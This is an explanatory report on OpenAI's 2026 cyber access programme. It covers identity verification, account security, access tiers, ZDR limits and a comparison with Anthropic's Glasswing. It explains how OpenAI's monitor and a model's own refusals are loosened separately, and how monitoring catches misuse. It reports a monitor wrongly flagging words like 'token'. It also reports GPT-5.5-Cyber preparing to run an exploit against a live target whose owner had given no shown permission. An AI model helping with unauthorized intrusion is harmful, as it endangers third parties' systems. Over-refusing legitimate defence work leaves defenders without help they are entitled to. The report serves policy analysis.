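It was much less certain that OpenAI would choose the hospital. In June, reviewers might ask about an organization's cybersecurity capabilities, and a team of three has few to describe. The ecosystem factor would not help the hospital either. In May, OpenAI said it was giving the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, which could include a hospital. But in June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that only vetted cybersecurity companies and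 researchers could use that model, which would exclude a hospital. The hospital would most likely get basic access, which OpenAI said was enough for most defensive work.

### A firm that tests clients' systems

Companies hire penetration-testing firms to break into their networks and report how they did it. These firms could apply in April through an OpenAI representative, and as security vendors they belonged to the group OpenAI considered first for GPT-5.4-Cyber. SpecterOps, one of the 17 companies on the April list, does this kind of work. Its inclusion suggests that OpenAI did not consider penetration testing disqualifying, though OpenAI did not publish the terms on which SpecterOps joined.

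It was unclear what a firm that sells penetration tests could do after approval. In June, OpenAI listed penetration testing among the supported kinds of work and let members test systems they did not own if they had explicit authorization. It also restricted access to "approved internal users and approved internal workflows" and said that members could not extend it to outside customers. The firm's testers are internal users and the client has authorized the test, but a test sold to a client may not count as an internal workflow.

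OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, as it stood in November, defines internal work as a team's own authorized work and excludes "externally offered security services", which seem to include paid penetration tests. This later wording makes it hard to maintain that OpenAI only meant to stop clients from using the model themselves, and that the firm's own staff could use it on a client's network and hand over the report. However, the same guide lets members use Daybreak on systems that their organization "is explicitly authorized to assess".

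The two rules are compatible if the permission covers cases like a company testing a supplier's system for its own protection. Under that reading, a testing firm could use Daybreak to secure its own network but not for the work it sells. OpenAI directed members to its separate Daybreak Partner Program for workflows that serve outside customers. A testing firm would have been wise to get a written answer from OpenAI before using the model on a client's network.

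## How did OpenAI verify applicants?

In April 2026, OpenAI used an outside company, Persona, to check the identity documents of individuals who applied to Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC). OpenAI then made its own decision about whether to admit them, so passing Persona's check did not guarantee access. Companies applied through an OpenAI representative. Neither route established that a member's later work was authorized.

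### The individual route

Individuals applied at chatgpt.com/cyber, as Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reported. They submitted a photo of a government-issued ID, which Persona processed, according to Willison. Persona sells identity checks to many online companies, including Anthropic.

A document check shows that a real person with that name exists and that the applicant has a picture of their ID, but not that the applicant is that person. Many identity checks therefore also require a selfie. For its separate age check in ChatGPT, OpenAI has Persona compare the user's selfie with the photo on the ID. The same comparison in TAC would stop an applicant who had only a scan of a stranger's passport.

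The check also tied a person to one ChatGPT account, but it only confirmed who held the account on the day it was done. If a thief took over the account a month later, OpenAI would still have the original member's name on file. OpenAI later tightened its account security rules to address this.

OpenAI then decided whether the applicant was eligible. In April it wrote that access would rest on "verification, trust signals, and accountability". A trust signal is evidence, beyond an identity document, that a user is legitimate. OpenAI did not list the signals, but in July Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave one example, "device health", which usually means that a device runs current software and shows no signs of tampering. Checking this may help catch fraudsters who run many fake accounts from compromised machines, but a healthy device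 is poor evidence that its owner defends networks for a living, because a criminal can also keep a laptop up to date.

Approval at the basic level therefore meant that an individual was a real person and that OpenAI had found no reason to reject their account. OpenAI had not necessarily confirmed that they worked in security. It asked members about that on the separate form for a higher tier. In May, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber came with "stronger verification", but did not say what the extra checks were.

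Some applicants could not tell whether verification had worked. On the day of the April announcement, a Hacker News user wrote that they had completed verification but that it seemed to have unlocked nothing in the API or Codex. The approval may have failed to take effect, or the user may have expected a new model and not noticed that existing models interrupted security work less often.

By November, OpenAI required applicants to have an eligible paid plan and secure their account with a physical key before starting Persona's identity check. After the check, they registered the key they would use for Daybreak and looked up the result. OpenAI warned that completing all of this "does not guarantee Daybreak approval".

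### The route for companies

In April, a company's OpenAI representative handled its request for access. OpenAI did not publish what the representative checked, but it would already have known something about existing customers, such as who signed the contract and paid the bills.

By November, companies went through a more formal process, which OpenAI set out in its onboarding guide:

1. The company fills in an intake form.
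2. Persona emails the contact named on the form and carries out a know-your-business (KYB) check.
3. OpenAI conducts its own "eligibility and suitability checks".
4. OpenAI tells the company which tier and models it may use.
5. The company's administrators turn on access for the staff or projects they choose.

A know-your-business (KYB) check usually confirms that a company is legally registered and identifies the people behind it. It can expose a fake company, but a registered company may still have no need for a model that helps write exploits. OpenAI has to judge that need in its suitability review, and it has not published the test it applies.

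Neither check identifies the employees who will use the model. OpenAI leaves that to the company, whose administrators can limit access to particular roles and projects. The controls are off by default, so approving a bank does not immediately give all its staff fewer refusals. A freelancer must show Persona a passport, but an employee of an approved bank may never have to. One reason for the difference is that an employer knows who its staff are and can dismiss them for misuse. But OpenAI depends on how carefully the employer chooses people, and a dishonest employee can gain access because of the company's reputation.

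### Nobody checked each task

OpenAI's rules required members to have permission for each job, but none of these checks showed that they had it. OpenAI did not ask members to prove it each time.

OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its developer guide, saying that trusted access governs "approved model access" and does not set the scope of an engagement. It recommends that developers whose AI agents can take sensitive actions compare each proposed action with the scope the client has approved. It also recommends that their software deny unauthorized actions, pause ambiguous ones until a human decides, keep logs, and stop if no review is available.

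This is good advice for an honest firm, whose agent might otherwise move from a client's test server to a supplier's. But a dishonest member can leave out the review, and OpenAI can catch that member only through its monitoring.

### Account security

Anyone who steals a verified account gets its access without showing an ID. On 30 April, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced a stricter security setting for ChatGPT accounts, which also protects Codex. OpenAI offered it to anyone at high risk of attack, including journalists and political dissidents. OpenAI made it compulsory from 1 June for individual TAC members who used the most capable and permissive models.

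The setting replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys. A passkey is a cryptographic credential, stored on a device or in a password manager, that works only on the genuine website. Members have no password that a fake website could steal.

OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, a help page, describes the other measures. Together with the physical key that OpenAI later required, they address these attacks:

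| Measure | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|
| Passkeys or security keys replace passwords and codes sent by email or text | A fake login page that collects passwords and codes |
| No account recovery by email or text message | A thief who controls the member's email account or phone number |
| A 48-hour wait after someone enters a recovery key | A thief who has found a recovery key, since the owner has time to notice |
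| Shorter sessions and an email at each login | Someone using a stolen laptop or a hijacked session |
| A physical key that holds its own passkey | A thief who copies a synced passkey from a password manager or cloud account |

Instead of following the June rule, companies could attest that their single sign-on, the system through which staff log in to all their work software, already resisted phishing. OpenAI took their word for this. By November, companies had to enforce single sign-on wherever they used Daybreak Red, the tier for specialized models. For GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialized model, OpenAI by default also accepted API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen API key alone was not enough to gain access.

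In July, OpenAI extended the rule to all individual TAC members and made it stricter. From 1 September they would need a passkey on a physical device. Those without one would return to the standard level of access, though they could keep using ChatGPT. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argued that the keys would disrupt criminals who create, validate and resell compromised accounts. Yubico has an interest in the policy because it makes such keys and sells a discounted pair to OpenAI's customers, but its reasoning is sound. A seller can send a password to fifty buyers but can give a physical key to only one at a time. However, a member could still lend the key to somebody or misuse the model personally.

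OpenAI also checks the model of each member's key. When someone registers a key, the key supplies signed information about its model, which OpenAI compares with its requirements. By November, OpenAI had listed two models, the TrustKey T110 and T120, as ineligible.

In August, OpenAI's help page said that the requirement would take effect on 1 September, and Yubico (2026) announced on that date that it had taken effect for all TAC members. By November, OpenAI's help pages said that existing individual members had until 1 October to comply. OpenAI may have applied the rule to new applicants in September and given existing members another month, but the help pages don't explain the change.

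Under the stricter rules, a member who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff cannot reset it. A member who turns the setting off gets ordinary recovery back but can lose TAC access. To regain access, they have to repeat the identity check, and OpenAI does not promise to approve them again.

In *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, the research firm Forrester noted that keys that only fit a USB-C port do not work with every phone, and that people with limited vision or dexterity may find them hard to use. It also warned that the rule could hinder equal access to the better models. This is in tension with OpenAI's promise of democratized access, although the price of a key is small compared with the damage someone could do with a stolen account that can write exploits.

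OpenAI does not offer Advanced Account Security on accounts that a large company manages or that are tied to an email domain a company has claimed. But members of a ChatGPT Business workspace who held individual access still had to meet the requirement. If the setting was missing from their account, OpenAI told them to contact support.

### Rejections without reasons

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company described applying as an individual to do research outside work. Persona's check succeeded, but OpenAI's page then displayed a message that either the researcher's identity "couldn't be verified" or the account was ineligible. The rejection was presumably OpenAI's own decision, but the message gave no reason for it.

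The message advised anyone who suspected a mistake to contact support. Support replied that it could not override or explain the result, and that TAC did not allow "retries or appeals". The researcher objected that the page had told them to try again, which they had done four or five times. A colleague on the same team had got in after several attempts on different devices. The researcher suspected that the problem arose because they had first applied through the organization form by accident, but the colleague's experience fits a technical fault equally well.

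OpenAI's advice was also unclear. In August, OpenAI said on its help page that verification "does not support retries or appeals", but a few lines later told people with a technical problem to retry. An applicant who got an unexplained error could not know which instruction applied. By November, OpenAI had changed the advice so that rejected applicants could submit again if the system offered another attempt, but support still could not overturn a decision.

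OpenAI gives more help with its separate verification of API customers, for which it lists common reasons for failure, such as an expired or blurry document, a cropped scan, or a portrait that does not match the selfie. It could publish a similar list for TAC's identity check without telling impostors much, since they already know basic requirements such as having an unexpired passport.

OpenAI's remedy for users whom its monitor had wrongly flagged was to apply to TAC, but Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* that their accounts sometimes could not get through TAC's verification. Vaughan also collected complaints that the monitor reacted to words like "token" and "vulnerability" regardless of what the user meant, and that a flag stayed on an account across unrelated sessions.

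These individual reports do not show how many honest applicants failed, and OpenAI has published no rejection rate.

### The August error

In August 2026, some individual members lost access they already had. In another forum thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a member who had used TAC for more than a month described losing the specialized options without an email or a warning. The application page looked as if they had never applied. Support told them that a technical issue had affected "a limited number of users" and that they should apply again. When they did, OpenAI found them ineligible.

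The member pointed out that they were not asking for special treatment, because OpenAI had approved them before its own mistake. Support answered that it could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Two other people in the thread said they had lost access at about the same time. One had exchanged over 20 messages with OpenAI's automated support and, at its suggestion, had turned on the stricter account security and verified again, but did not get access back.

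OpenAI confirmed on its help page that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected individual accounts in Daybreak Blue. It added, "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption." Members who were emailed about the issue could reapply, but OpenAI would judge them under its current requirements and did not promise to readmit them.

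OpenAI did not say what had gone wrong. Its wording suggests that the process had approved people it should not have, or had approved them without completing a check, and that OpenAI withdrew their access after fixing the fault. If so, some accounts had reduced safeguards for weeks without proper verification. The fault may instead have damaged the records of properly verified members, in which case OpenAI removed legitimate defenders and left them at risk of being rejected in a new decision.

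Under either reading, OpenAI handled the members badly. It had good reason to ask for a new check if it no longer trusted the old one, but it could have let members keep their access briefly while they reapplied, or had a person review those whom the new check rejected. A defender who suddenly loses access may be relying on the tool to investigate an intrusion. Reviewing the rejections would have taken OpenAI little work if the number of affected members was as small as support said.

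### The privacy dispute over Persona

Applicants had to trust Persona with a passport or driving licence, but by April some people had reason to distrust the company. On 16 February, eleven days after the pilot opened, three security researchers published an investigation of Persona. They had found source code for its website that anyone could download from a test address under withpersona-gov.com, a domain Persona had set up for US government customers. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that there were nearly 2,500 files, and that they showed Persona checking faces against watchlists and screening people against lists of politically exposed persons (politicians and others in prominent public positions).

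One of the researchers, vmfunc (2026), published an email exchange with Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, in *the watchers, pt. 2*. The researchers had found 269 kinds of verification check in the code, and a function for sending reports of suspicious activity to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. Public records showed that an address named "openai-watchlistdb" had existed on Persona's domain since November 2023. The researchers estimated that this was about 18 months before OpenAI told users it might verify their identities.

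The researchers had found code for features that Persona offers to all kinds of customers, including banks, which are legally required to report suspicious transactions. They could not tell from the code which features OpenAI used. Some readers concluded that OpenAI was reporting its users to the government, but the researchers had not shown this. They had not found any users' documents exposed, either.

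Song replied that the OpenAI service compared only a name, birth date and country with public sanctions lists. He wrote that it used no facial recognition and stored nothing, and that Persona sent no OpenAI data to FinCEN or its Canadian counterpart. He backed this with a signed statement. Persona's case study about OpenAI fits his account, since it describes OpenAI choosing sanctions screening at sign-up because asking everyone for an ID "seemed excessive". But both sources come from Persona, and vmfunc noted that nobody outside could confirm what the service did with the data.

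Song's assurances about the watchlist service also do not fully cover TAC, because a service that receives only a name, a birth date and a country cannot be the one that examines a passport. He said that OpenAI did not use Persona's product for politically exposed persons, and that it kept verification data for one year, within Persona's limit of three. But he left nine of the researchers' eighteen questions unanswered, including what makes a face "suspicious" in one of Persona's checks and what its experimental models detect. He also did not say whether police could obtain the data of people whom a customer had rejected.

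Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, explained in *Post-incident review* that the exposure happened because an engineer had left source maps turned on. These files turn a website's compressed code back into readable text. Harris wrote that browsers already download this code, that it held no passwords or customer data, and that Persona took the address down 24 minutes after its security team heard of the report. He conceded that Persona had no clear policy on source maps for test systems and had paid too little attention to how the exposure would look. Persona then banned public source maps everywhere and began blocking requests for them automatically.

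Harris's technical point is persuasive, and the leak gives little reason to think that Persona had exposed anyone's passport. But it is fair to expect more care from a company that holds identity documents than from others. The researchers' complaint about disclosure also remains valid, because applicants could not find out which of the 269 checks Persona would run on them.

OpenAI was in a better position than Persona to answer that, because Persona describes itself as mainly a data processor, which handles information on behalf of the company requesting the check. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Ars Technica asked about the findings for *Fury over Discord’s age checks explodes after shady Persona test in UK*. OpenAI has since told users that, for its age check, it does not receive the ID itself from Persona and learns only what it needs, such as a date of birth. That statement does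 not cover TAC, for which OpenAI might want to know more. Arrangements differ between Persona's customers. Anthropic, for example, can open verification records on Persona's platform for purposes such as reviewing an appeal.

Objections to OpenAI's identity checks predated TAC. In a forum post titled *We need to talk about org verification*, a developer called the separate check for API customers ineffective and an intrusion on privacy. TAC's check is arguably more intrusive. Many security researchers publish under a handle, and the check links their legal name to an account that OpenAI monitors for misuse and that may contain details of unpatched flaws. Researchers who refused the check could still use OpenAI's general models, but with the interruptions that had led OpenAI to create TAC.

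## What did each tier allow?

In April 2026, OpenAI's customers could do security work at three broad levels of access. Customers without approval could use general models such as GPT-5.4 with the standard safeguards. Approved members of Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) used the same models with fewer interruptions. Members in the highest tiers could also use the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI prohibited some acts, such as stealing data, at every level.

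### The April tiers

Ordinary access already covered a good deal of security work. In its GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI said it had trained the model to help as much as possible on most dual-use topics, but to refuse to help with things like creating malware, stealing credentials and chaining several exploits together. OpenAI said it had also trained the model to avoid needless refusals and excessive warnings.

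OpenAI had changed how it handled suspicious requests since February. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it had sent some users' work to an older, weaker model. With GPT-5.4, released in March, it instead blocked individual messages for some customers and took action against accounts that looked malicious. An honest user of GPT-5.4 might therefore get an error or a warning, but no longer had to wonder which model had answered.

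At the basic TAC level, OpenAI relaxed these checks for dual-use work. In the announcement, it also mentioned "additional tiers" above that level and "the highest tiers". Read literally, the plurals mean that at least two new tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, and there may have been others below them that did not. OpenAI did not say how many tiers there were, what evidence a member needed to move up, or what the middle tiers offered. In May it listed only one level above basic TAC access, so it had either simplified the scheme or worded the April post loosely.

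OpenAI also left out details that a security team would need to plan, such as the price of GPT-5.4-Cyber, any usage limits, and whether members would access it through ChatGPT, Codex or the API.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, places TAC in a "middle position" between releasing a model to everyone and restricting it to a small closed group. This describes the programme as a whole better than it describes the top tiers. Anyone could apply for basic access, but OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a few hundred users it had vetted, which is closer to a closed group.

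### Two ways to loosen a model

The model can refuse a security request, or the outside monitor can block it. OpenAI can loosen either restriction without changing the other.

OpenAI can relax the monitor for an approved account without changing the model, so that the monitor allows requests it would block from other accounts. This permission is easy to grant and withdraw, and it can be limited to certain kinds of request. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse requests that clearly enable harm, and had used the monitor to stop people outside TAC from getting help with large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents or with developing chained exploits.

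Relaxing a monitor doesn't stop the model itself from refusing requests. To reduce those refusals, OpenAI can train a separate version of the model, as it did with GPT-5.4-Cyber. Everyone with access to that version gets fewer refusals, so OpenAI restricts access to it more tightly.

Refusals can also hide a model's abilities. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the launch version and a version with reduced refusals to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. When the launch version refused a task, the US testers used the other version. A model that refuses less can therefore be much more useful to a defender or an attacker without being more capable.

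The April levels combined the two methods as follows:

| Access | Model | Outside monitor | The model's own refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | General models such as GPT-5.4 | Standard | Standard training |
| Basic TAC | The same general models | Relaxed for approved dual-use work | Standard training |
| Highest tiers | GPT-5.4-Cyber | OpenAI did not describe its settings | OpenAI trained it to refuse less |

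OpenAI kept this division in August. Daybreak Blue removed some guardrails, and Daybreak Red gave access to specialized models (Poireault, 2026, *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*).

### GPT-5.4-Cyber

OpenAI described GPT-5.4-Cyber as a version of GPT-5.4 with a lower "refusal boundary" for legitimate security work, meaning it would help with requests closer to causing damage than those GPT-5.4 would accept. OpenAI did not publish examples or refusal rates in April to show how large the difference was.

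OpenAI named only one new ability, binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Programmers write readable source code with meaningful names and explanatory comments. A compiler translates it into a binary, a set of machine instructions that lacks most of those names and comments. Software companies usually give customers only the binary. A reverse engineer works backwards from it to find out how the program's parts fit together and what the program does with the data it receives.

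Defenders need to analyze binaries because they often don't have the source code. Criminals don't supply it with their malware, so an analyst must study the binary to learn what the malware steals or how to detect it. Suppliers of commercial products, such as hospital scanners, often don't share it either. Even when they do, someone may have tampered with the program during or after compilation, which only the binary would show. OpenAI said that GPT-5.4-Cyber could help professionals check compiled software for signs of malware and vulnerabilities, and assess how well it would withstand an attack.

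Attackers also use reverse engineering to look for flaws in commercial products and to learn what a security update fixed, by comparing the program before and after the update. They can then attack customers who haven't installed it. This gave OpenAI a reason to begin with a small group.

It is less clear that the ability was new. In one of OpenAI's tests on simulated networks, GPT-5.4 had to find a server's program, reverse engineer it and use the result to break in. It succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. It also solved 88% of a set of professional capture-the-flag challenges, some of which involve reverse engineering, when allowed 12 attempts at each. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.4-Cyber for "additional cyber capabilities", but the announcement included no scores comparing the two models. Much of the difference may have been that GPT-5.4-Cyber refused fewer requests for work that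 GPT-5.4 could already do.

In May, OpenAI listed binary reverse engineering among the tasks that basic TAC approval made easier with GPT-5.5, but its June help page put reverse engineering with the riskier tasks for which members might need GPT-5.5-Cyber. The same page listed malware analysis both as a use for basic TAC and as a reason to seek the specialized model, so a malware analyst could not be sure from the page which level to request.

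General models have since become much better at reverse engineering. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, which tests models on compiled programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the challenges at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Once a general model is this skilled, withholding a specialized model no longer keeps the ability from users, so OpenAI can restrict reverse engineering only through the general model's refusals and the monitor.

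### Confidential code and Zero Data Retention

The way OpenAI monitored GPT-5.4 helps explain why it warned in April that it might limit Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for permissive models.

Where OpenAI kept a customer's data, it could let a doubtful request through, study the account later and act on what it found, and have a person review the most worrying cases. Under ZDR, it had much less to review, so for ZDR customers outside TAC it used classifiers to block individual messages that seemed high-risk. When it released GPT-5.4, OpenAI said these blocks would sometimes catch legitimate requests.

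Blocking individual messages works poorly for a permissive model, because members use it for requests that look dangerous. Misuse is more likely to show up in a pattern of requests. Suppose a member says they are testing one client's network, but over a month asks about forty unrelated companies. Each request might look like normal penetration testing, and OpenAI would notice the problem only if it had a record of the earlier ones.

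OpenAI also knows less about customers who come through another company's platform. The platform can attach an identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can act against one user without affecting the others. But OpenAI can't tell from an identifier who the user is, or whether a system's owner has agreed to a test.

The limits are a problem for customers whose code is confidential. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that some users of GPT-5.4-Cyber might have to give up ZDR so that OpenAI could see how they used it. A bank might be unwilling to let OpenAI keep descriptions of its unpatched flaws, and a security consultancy might have promised its clients that no third party would store their code. Either could keep ZDR by staying with a general model, but would then go without the help it applied for.

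OpenAI did not rule out combining TAC with ZDR. In March, GPT-5.4's message-by-message blocks for ZDR customers applied only to those outside TAC, so at least some basic members could have both. In June, OpenAI told members that TAC did not include ZDR by default and to discuss retention with their OpenAI contact. In its November developer guide, OpenAI likewise treats retention as a separate approval, which a customer must confirm for the particular API account.

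As a compromise, OpenAI arranged with some API customers that do a lot of security work either to keep only the content its classifiers flagged as a severe risk, or to exchange threat information with them. Keeping only flagged content is less intrusive than keeping everything, but the benefit to users of a permissive model would be limited, because prompts about their most serious security flaws are the most likely to be flagged.

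### OpenAI's example from May

On 7 May, OpenAI published two example requests and showed how the answers from GPT-5.5 and its permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, changed with the level of access. OpenAI had published nothing similar for GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, so this is the clearest account of how the levels differed in practice.

The first request was for a proof of concept, a small program that shows that a flaw is real. The flaw was a critical one in React, a toolkit for building web pages, and React's developers had disclosed it in December 2025. A defender can use such a program to test a patch. If the attack succeeds on the old version and fails on the new one, the patch probably works. However, this purpose was not stated in the request.

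OpenAI showed two possible outcomes at the default level. In one, the system flagged the conversation as a possible cybersecurity risk and suggested that the user rephrase the request or apply to TAC. In the other, the model declined to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a tool to find affected versions, rules for detecting attacks, and a description of the flaw without the exploit details.

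With TAC, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit. It also built a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, documented the result, and offered to add a repaired version for comparison.

OpenAI said that TAC members got fewer refusals from its classifiers, which would explain why this answer came without a warning. But the default model itself had also declined, and relaxing classifiers outside the model should not change that. Perhaps OpenAI tells the model that the user is approved, or perhaps the model's answers vary and OpenAI chose one in which it helped. By November, OpenAI was telling developers that "access and model behavior" depend on the approved organization and project, which fits the first explanation. If that is right, basic TAC access relaxed the classifiers and also changed how the model responded.

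The second request was to test the exploit on a live system by running a harmless command that reports the operating system. GPT-5.5 with TAC declined, but offered to help the user check their own systems and decide what to repair first. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared a way to run the test and tried it on the vulnerable server, where it broke in and retrieved the system's details. OpenAI did not show the model attacking an outside system.

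The two requests differed in their target. Running an exploit on a private test server harms nobody, but running it on a live system without the owner's permission is an intrusion, even if the command does no damage. The second request contained only a placeholder address and no information about who owned the system. GPT-5.5-Cyber helped anyway, so preventing misuse depended on OpenAI's vetting and monitoring.

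OpenAI recommended that most defenders start with GPT-5.5 under TAC and seek GPT-5.5-Cyber only if they still met refusals in authorized work. That is sensible advice for a hospital checking its patches, but a penetration tester would quickly meet refusals, because clients pay testers to find out whether an attack works on the clients' own systems.

The first request shows how hard it is to decide what everyone should have access to. OpenAI had consulted a group of advisers, the Cyber Frontier Risk Council, about safeguards that might obstruct defenders. The advisers wanted much authorized vulnerability research to remain available without special access if people worked on their own, open-source or laboratory systems and produced only defensive results, such as tests of a patch. The purpose of the React request fits that advice, but the result was a working exploit that somebody could use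 against other people's servers. OpenAI's decision to reserve it for verified users is therefore reasonable, although attack code for a flaw that has been public for months may already be available elsewhere.

OpenAI chose both requests and published only one answer for each approved level, so the example shows that such answers were possible but not how often members got them. OpenAI did not publish refusal measurements until August. In May, it listed secure code review as a use for TAC, but by June its help page described this work as suitable for GPT-5.5 without approval. OpenAI did not say whether it had relaxed the default safeguards or only changed its description of them.

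### What stayed prohibited

OpenAI banned malicious or unauthorized work at every tier, and in February it added that calling an activity testing, research or automation did not make it acceptable. Members with GPT-5.4-Cyber, like ordinary account holders, were therefore still forbidden to steal data, deploy malware or run destructive tests on other people's systems.

OpenAI enforced the rule partly through its safeguards. In May it said these still blocked TAC members from stealing credentials, deploying malware, exploiting third parties' systems, hiding an intrusion, and keeping access to a system after breaking in (persistence).

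Some of these blocks conflict with legitimate work. Security testers work on clients' networks, which belong to third parties, and a client may want to know whether its staff would notice a hidden intruder. OpenAI had listed research on evading detection as a supported use of TAC since February, but it did not explain how members could study evasion without triggering the block on stealth. In its February risk assessment, OpenAI acknowledged that experts may disagree about how to classify borderline requests.

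Approved members could therefore still get refusals. In June, OpenAI advised them to check that they were using the approved workspace and model, and then to send support the exact message they had received and a short description of the task, without sensitive details.

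## How did OpenAI's approach differ from Anthropic's?

On 7 April 2026, a week before OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 50 organizations. OpenAI let any individual apply for basic TAC access with an ID. The companies differed less in how they released their most sensitive models, because OpenAI also chose who could use the permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber.

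### Project Glasswing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called its programme Project Glasswing. Its launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security vendors Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could look for flaws in their own and open-source code. Five of the partners (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also among the 17 companies that OpenAI named on 16 April.

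Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, ten times what OpenAI had offered in February. The difference in practical value may be smaller, because Mythos Preview was expensive. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security, $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

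Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because, in a few weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

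Anthropic expected that others would soon have similar capabilities, and wanted the owners of widely used software to fix its flaws before then. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to eventually offer equally capable models to all its users. It needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs before it could do so, and planned to test them first on a less risky model.

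### OpenAI's action plan

Later in April, OpenAI expanded on its objection to letting anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" in an action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI rejected both limiting such systems to "a very small number of approved partners" and releasing them without restrictions, though the plan does not mention Anthropic.

OpenAI reasoned that attackers were already using AI for phishing and malware, that even a mid-tier model gave them a real advantage, and that the most advanced capabilities would almost certainly spread around the world. If so, keeping good tools from defenders would leave them worse off without stopping the attackers. OpenAI called its alternative "controlled acceleration", which meant getting advanced models to trusted defenders quickly, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models.

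Under the plan, OpenAI would also give priority to companies whose work protects thousands or millions of other people, and it would start with the financial industry. This may explain why so many of the companies it named in April were financial firms.

OpenAI acknowledged that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not run such models themselves. It planned to reach them through intermediaries such as security vendors and firms that manage security for other organizations. TechInformed pointed out that this leaves more oversight to the intermediaries, and that attackers already abuse the remote-management tools such firms rely on. For a small water utility, the plan resembles Glasswing because in both, a larger company gets the model and the utility benefits from that company's work.

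### The case for a head start

Restricting a model makes most sense if finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that it has. A developer has to check that a patch does not break anything, and then each customer's administrators have to test it again before installing it. This testing matters because a faulty update can cause widespread disruption, as one from CrowdStrike did at airports around the world in 2024. If everyone gets a powerful model on the same day, attackers can exploit flaws while defenders are still testing the patches. Giving the model to the software's makers first lets them finish some of that work before attackers can use it.

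A small group can also protect many people if it maintains software they rely on. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

By June, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Giving the model to thousands more people would probably have added to the backlog. But a head start helps defenders only if they patch the flaws before it ends, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Three security organizations concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term.

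Secrecy also has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon note that outsiders cannot easily check a developer's claims about a model they cannot use, and that restricted access puts organizations without it at a disadvantage.

### The case for wider access

Apple can patch its operating system for all its customers, but it cannot fix a hospital's own booking software or a town's badly configured network. Only the people responsible for those systems can do that, and they need their own tools. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt make this point in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* about software that the US government writes for itself. Glasswing does not cover that software, and nobody outside the government can repair it.

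Small open-source projects have a similar problem, because a volunteer with no security team may maintain code that many companies use. Anthropic let maintainers apply for Mythos Preview through a separate open-source programme, while OpenAI's basic tier was open to any maintainer who could pass its checks. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that limiting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organizations and everyone else.

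Access alone may not close that gap. Ee and Kraprayoon wrote that neither company had a concrete strategy for turning model access into better defence at the organizations that most need it. A hospital, for example, needs staff who can supervise the tool and install fixes without interrupting care. Mythos also costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt. This is a problem for both programmes, but a bigger one for OpenAI's, whose case depends on small teams being able to use what they receive.

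The two arguments mostly apply to different software. A head start helps most with software that millions of people use, since one patch can protect them all, while wider access helps most with systems that only their owners can repair. A company could therefore give a new model to the makers of widely used software first and to other defenders a few months later.

### Willison's objection

Willison pointed out that OpenAI's best security tools required a separate application form, which he said did not feel "particularly different" from Glasswing.

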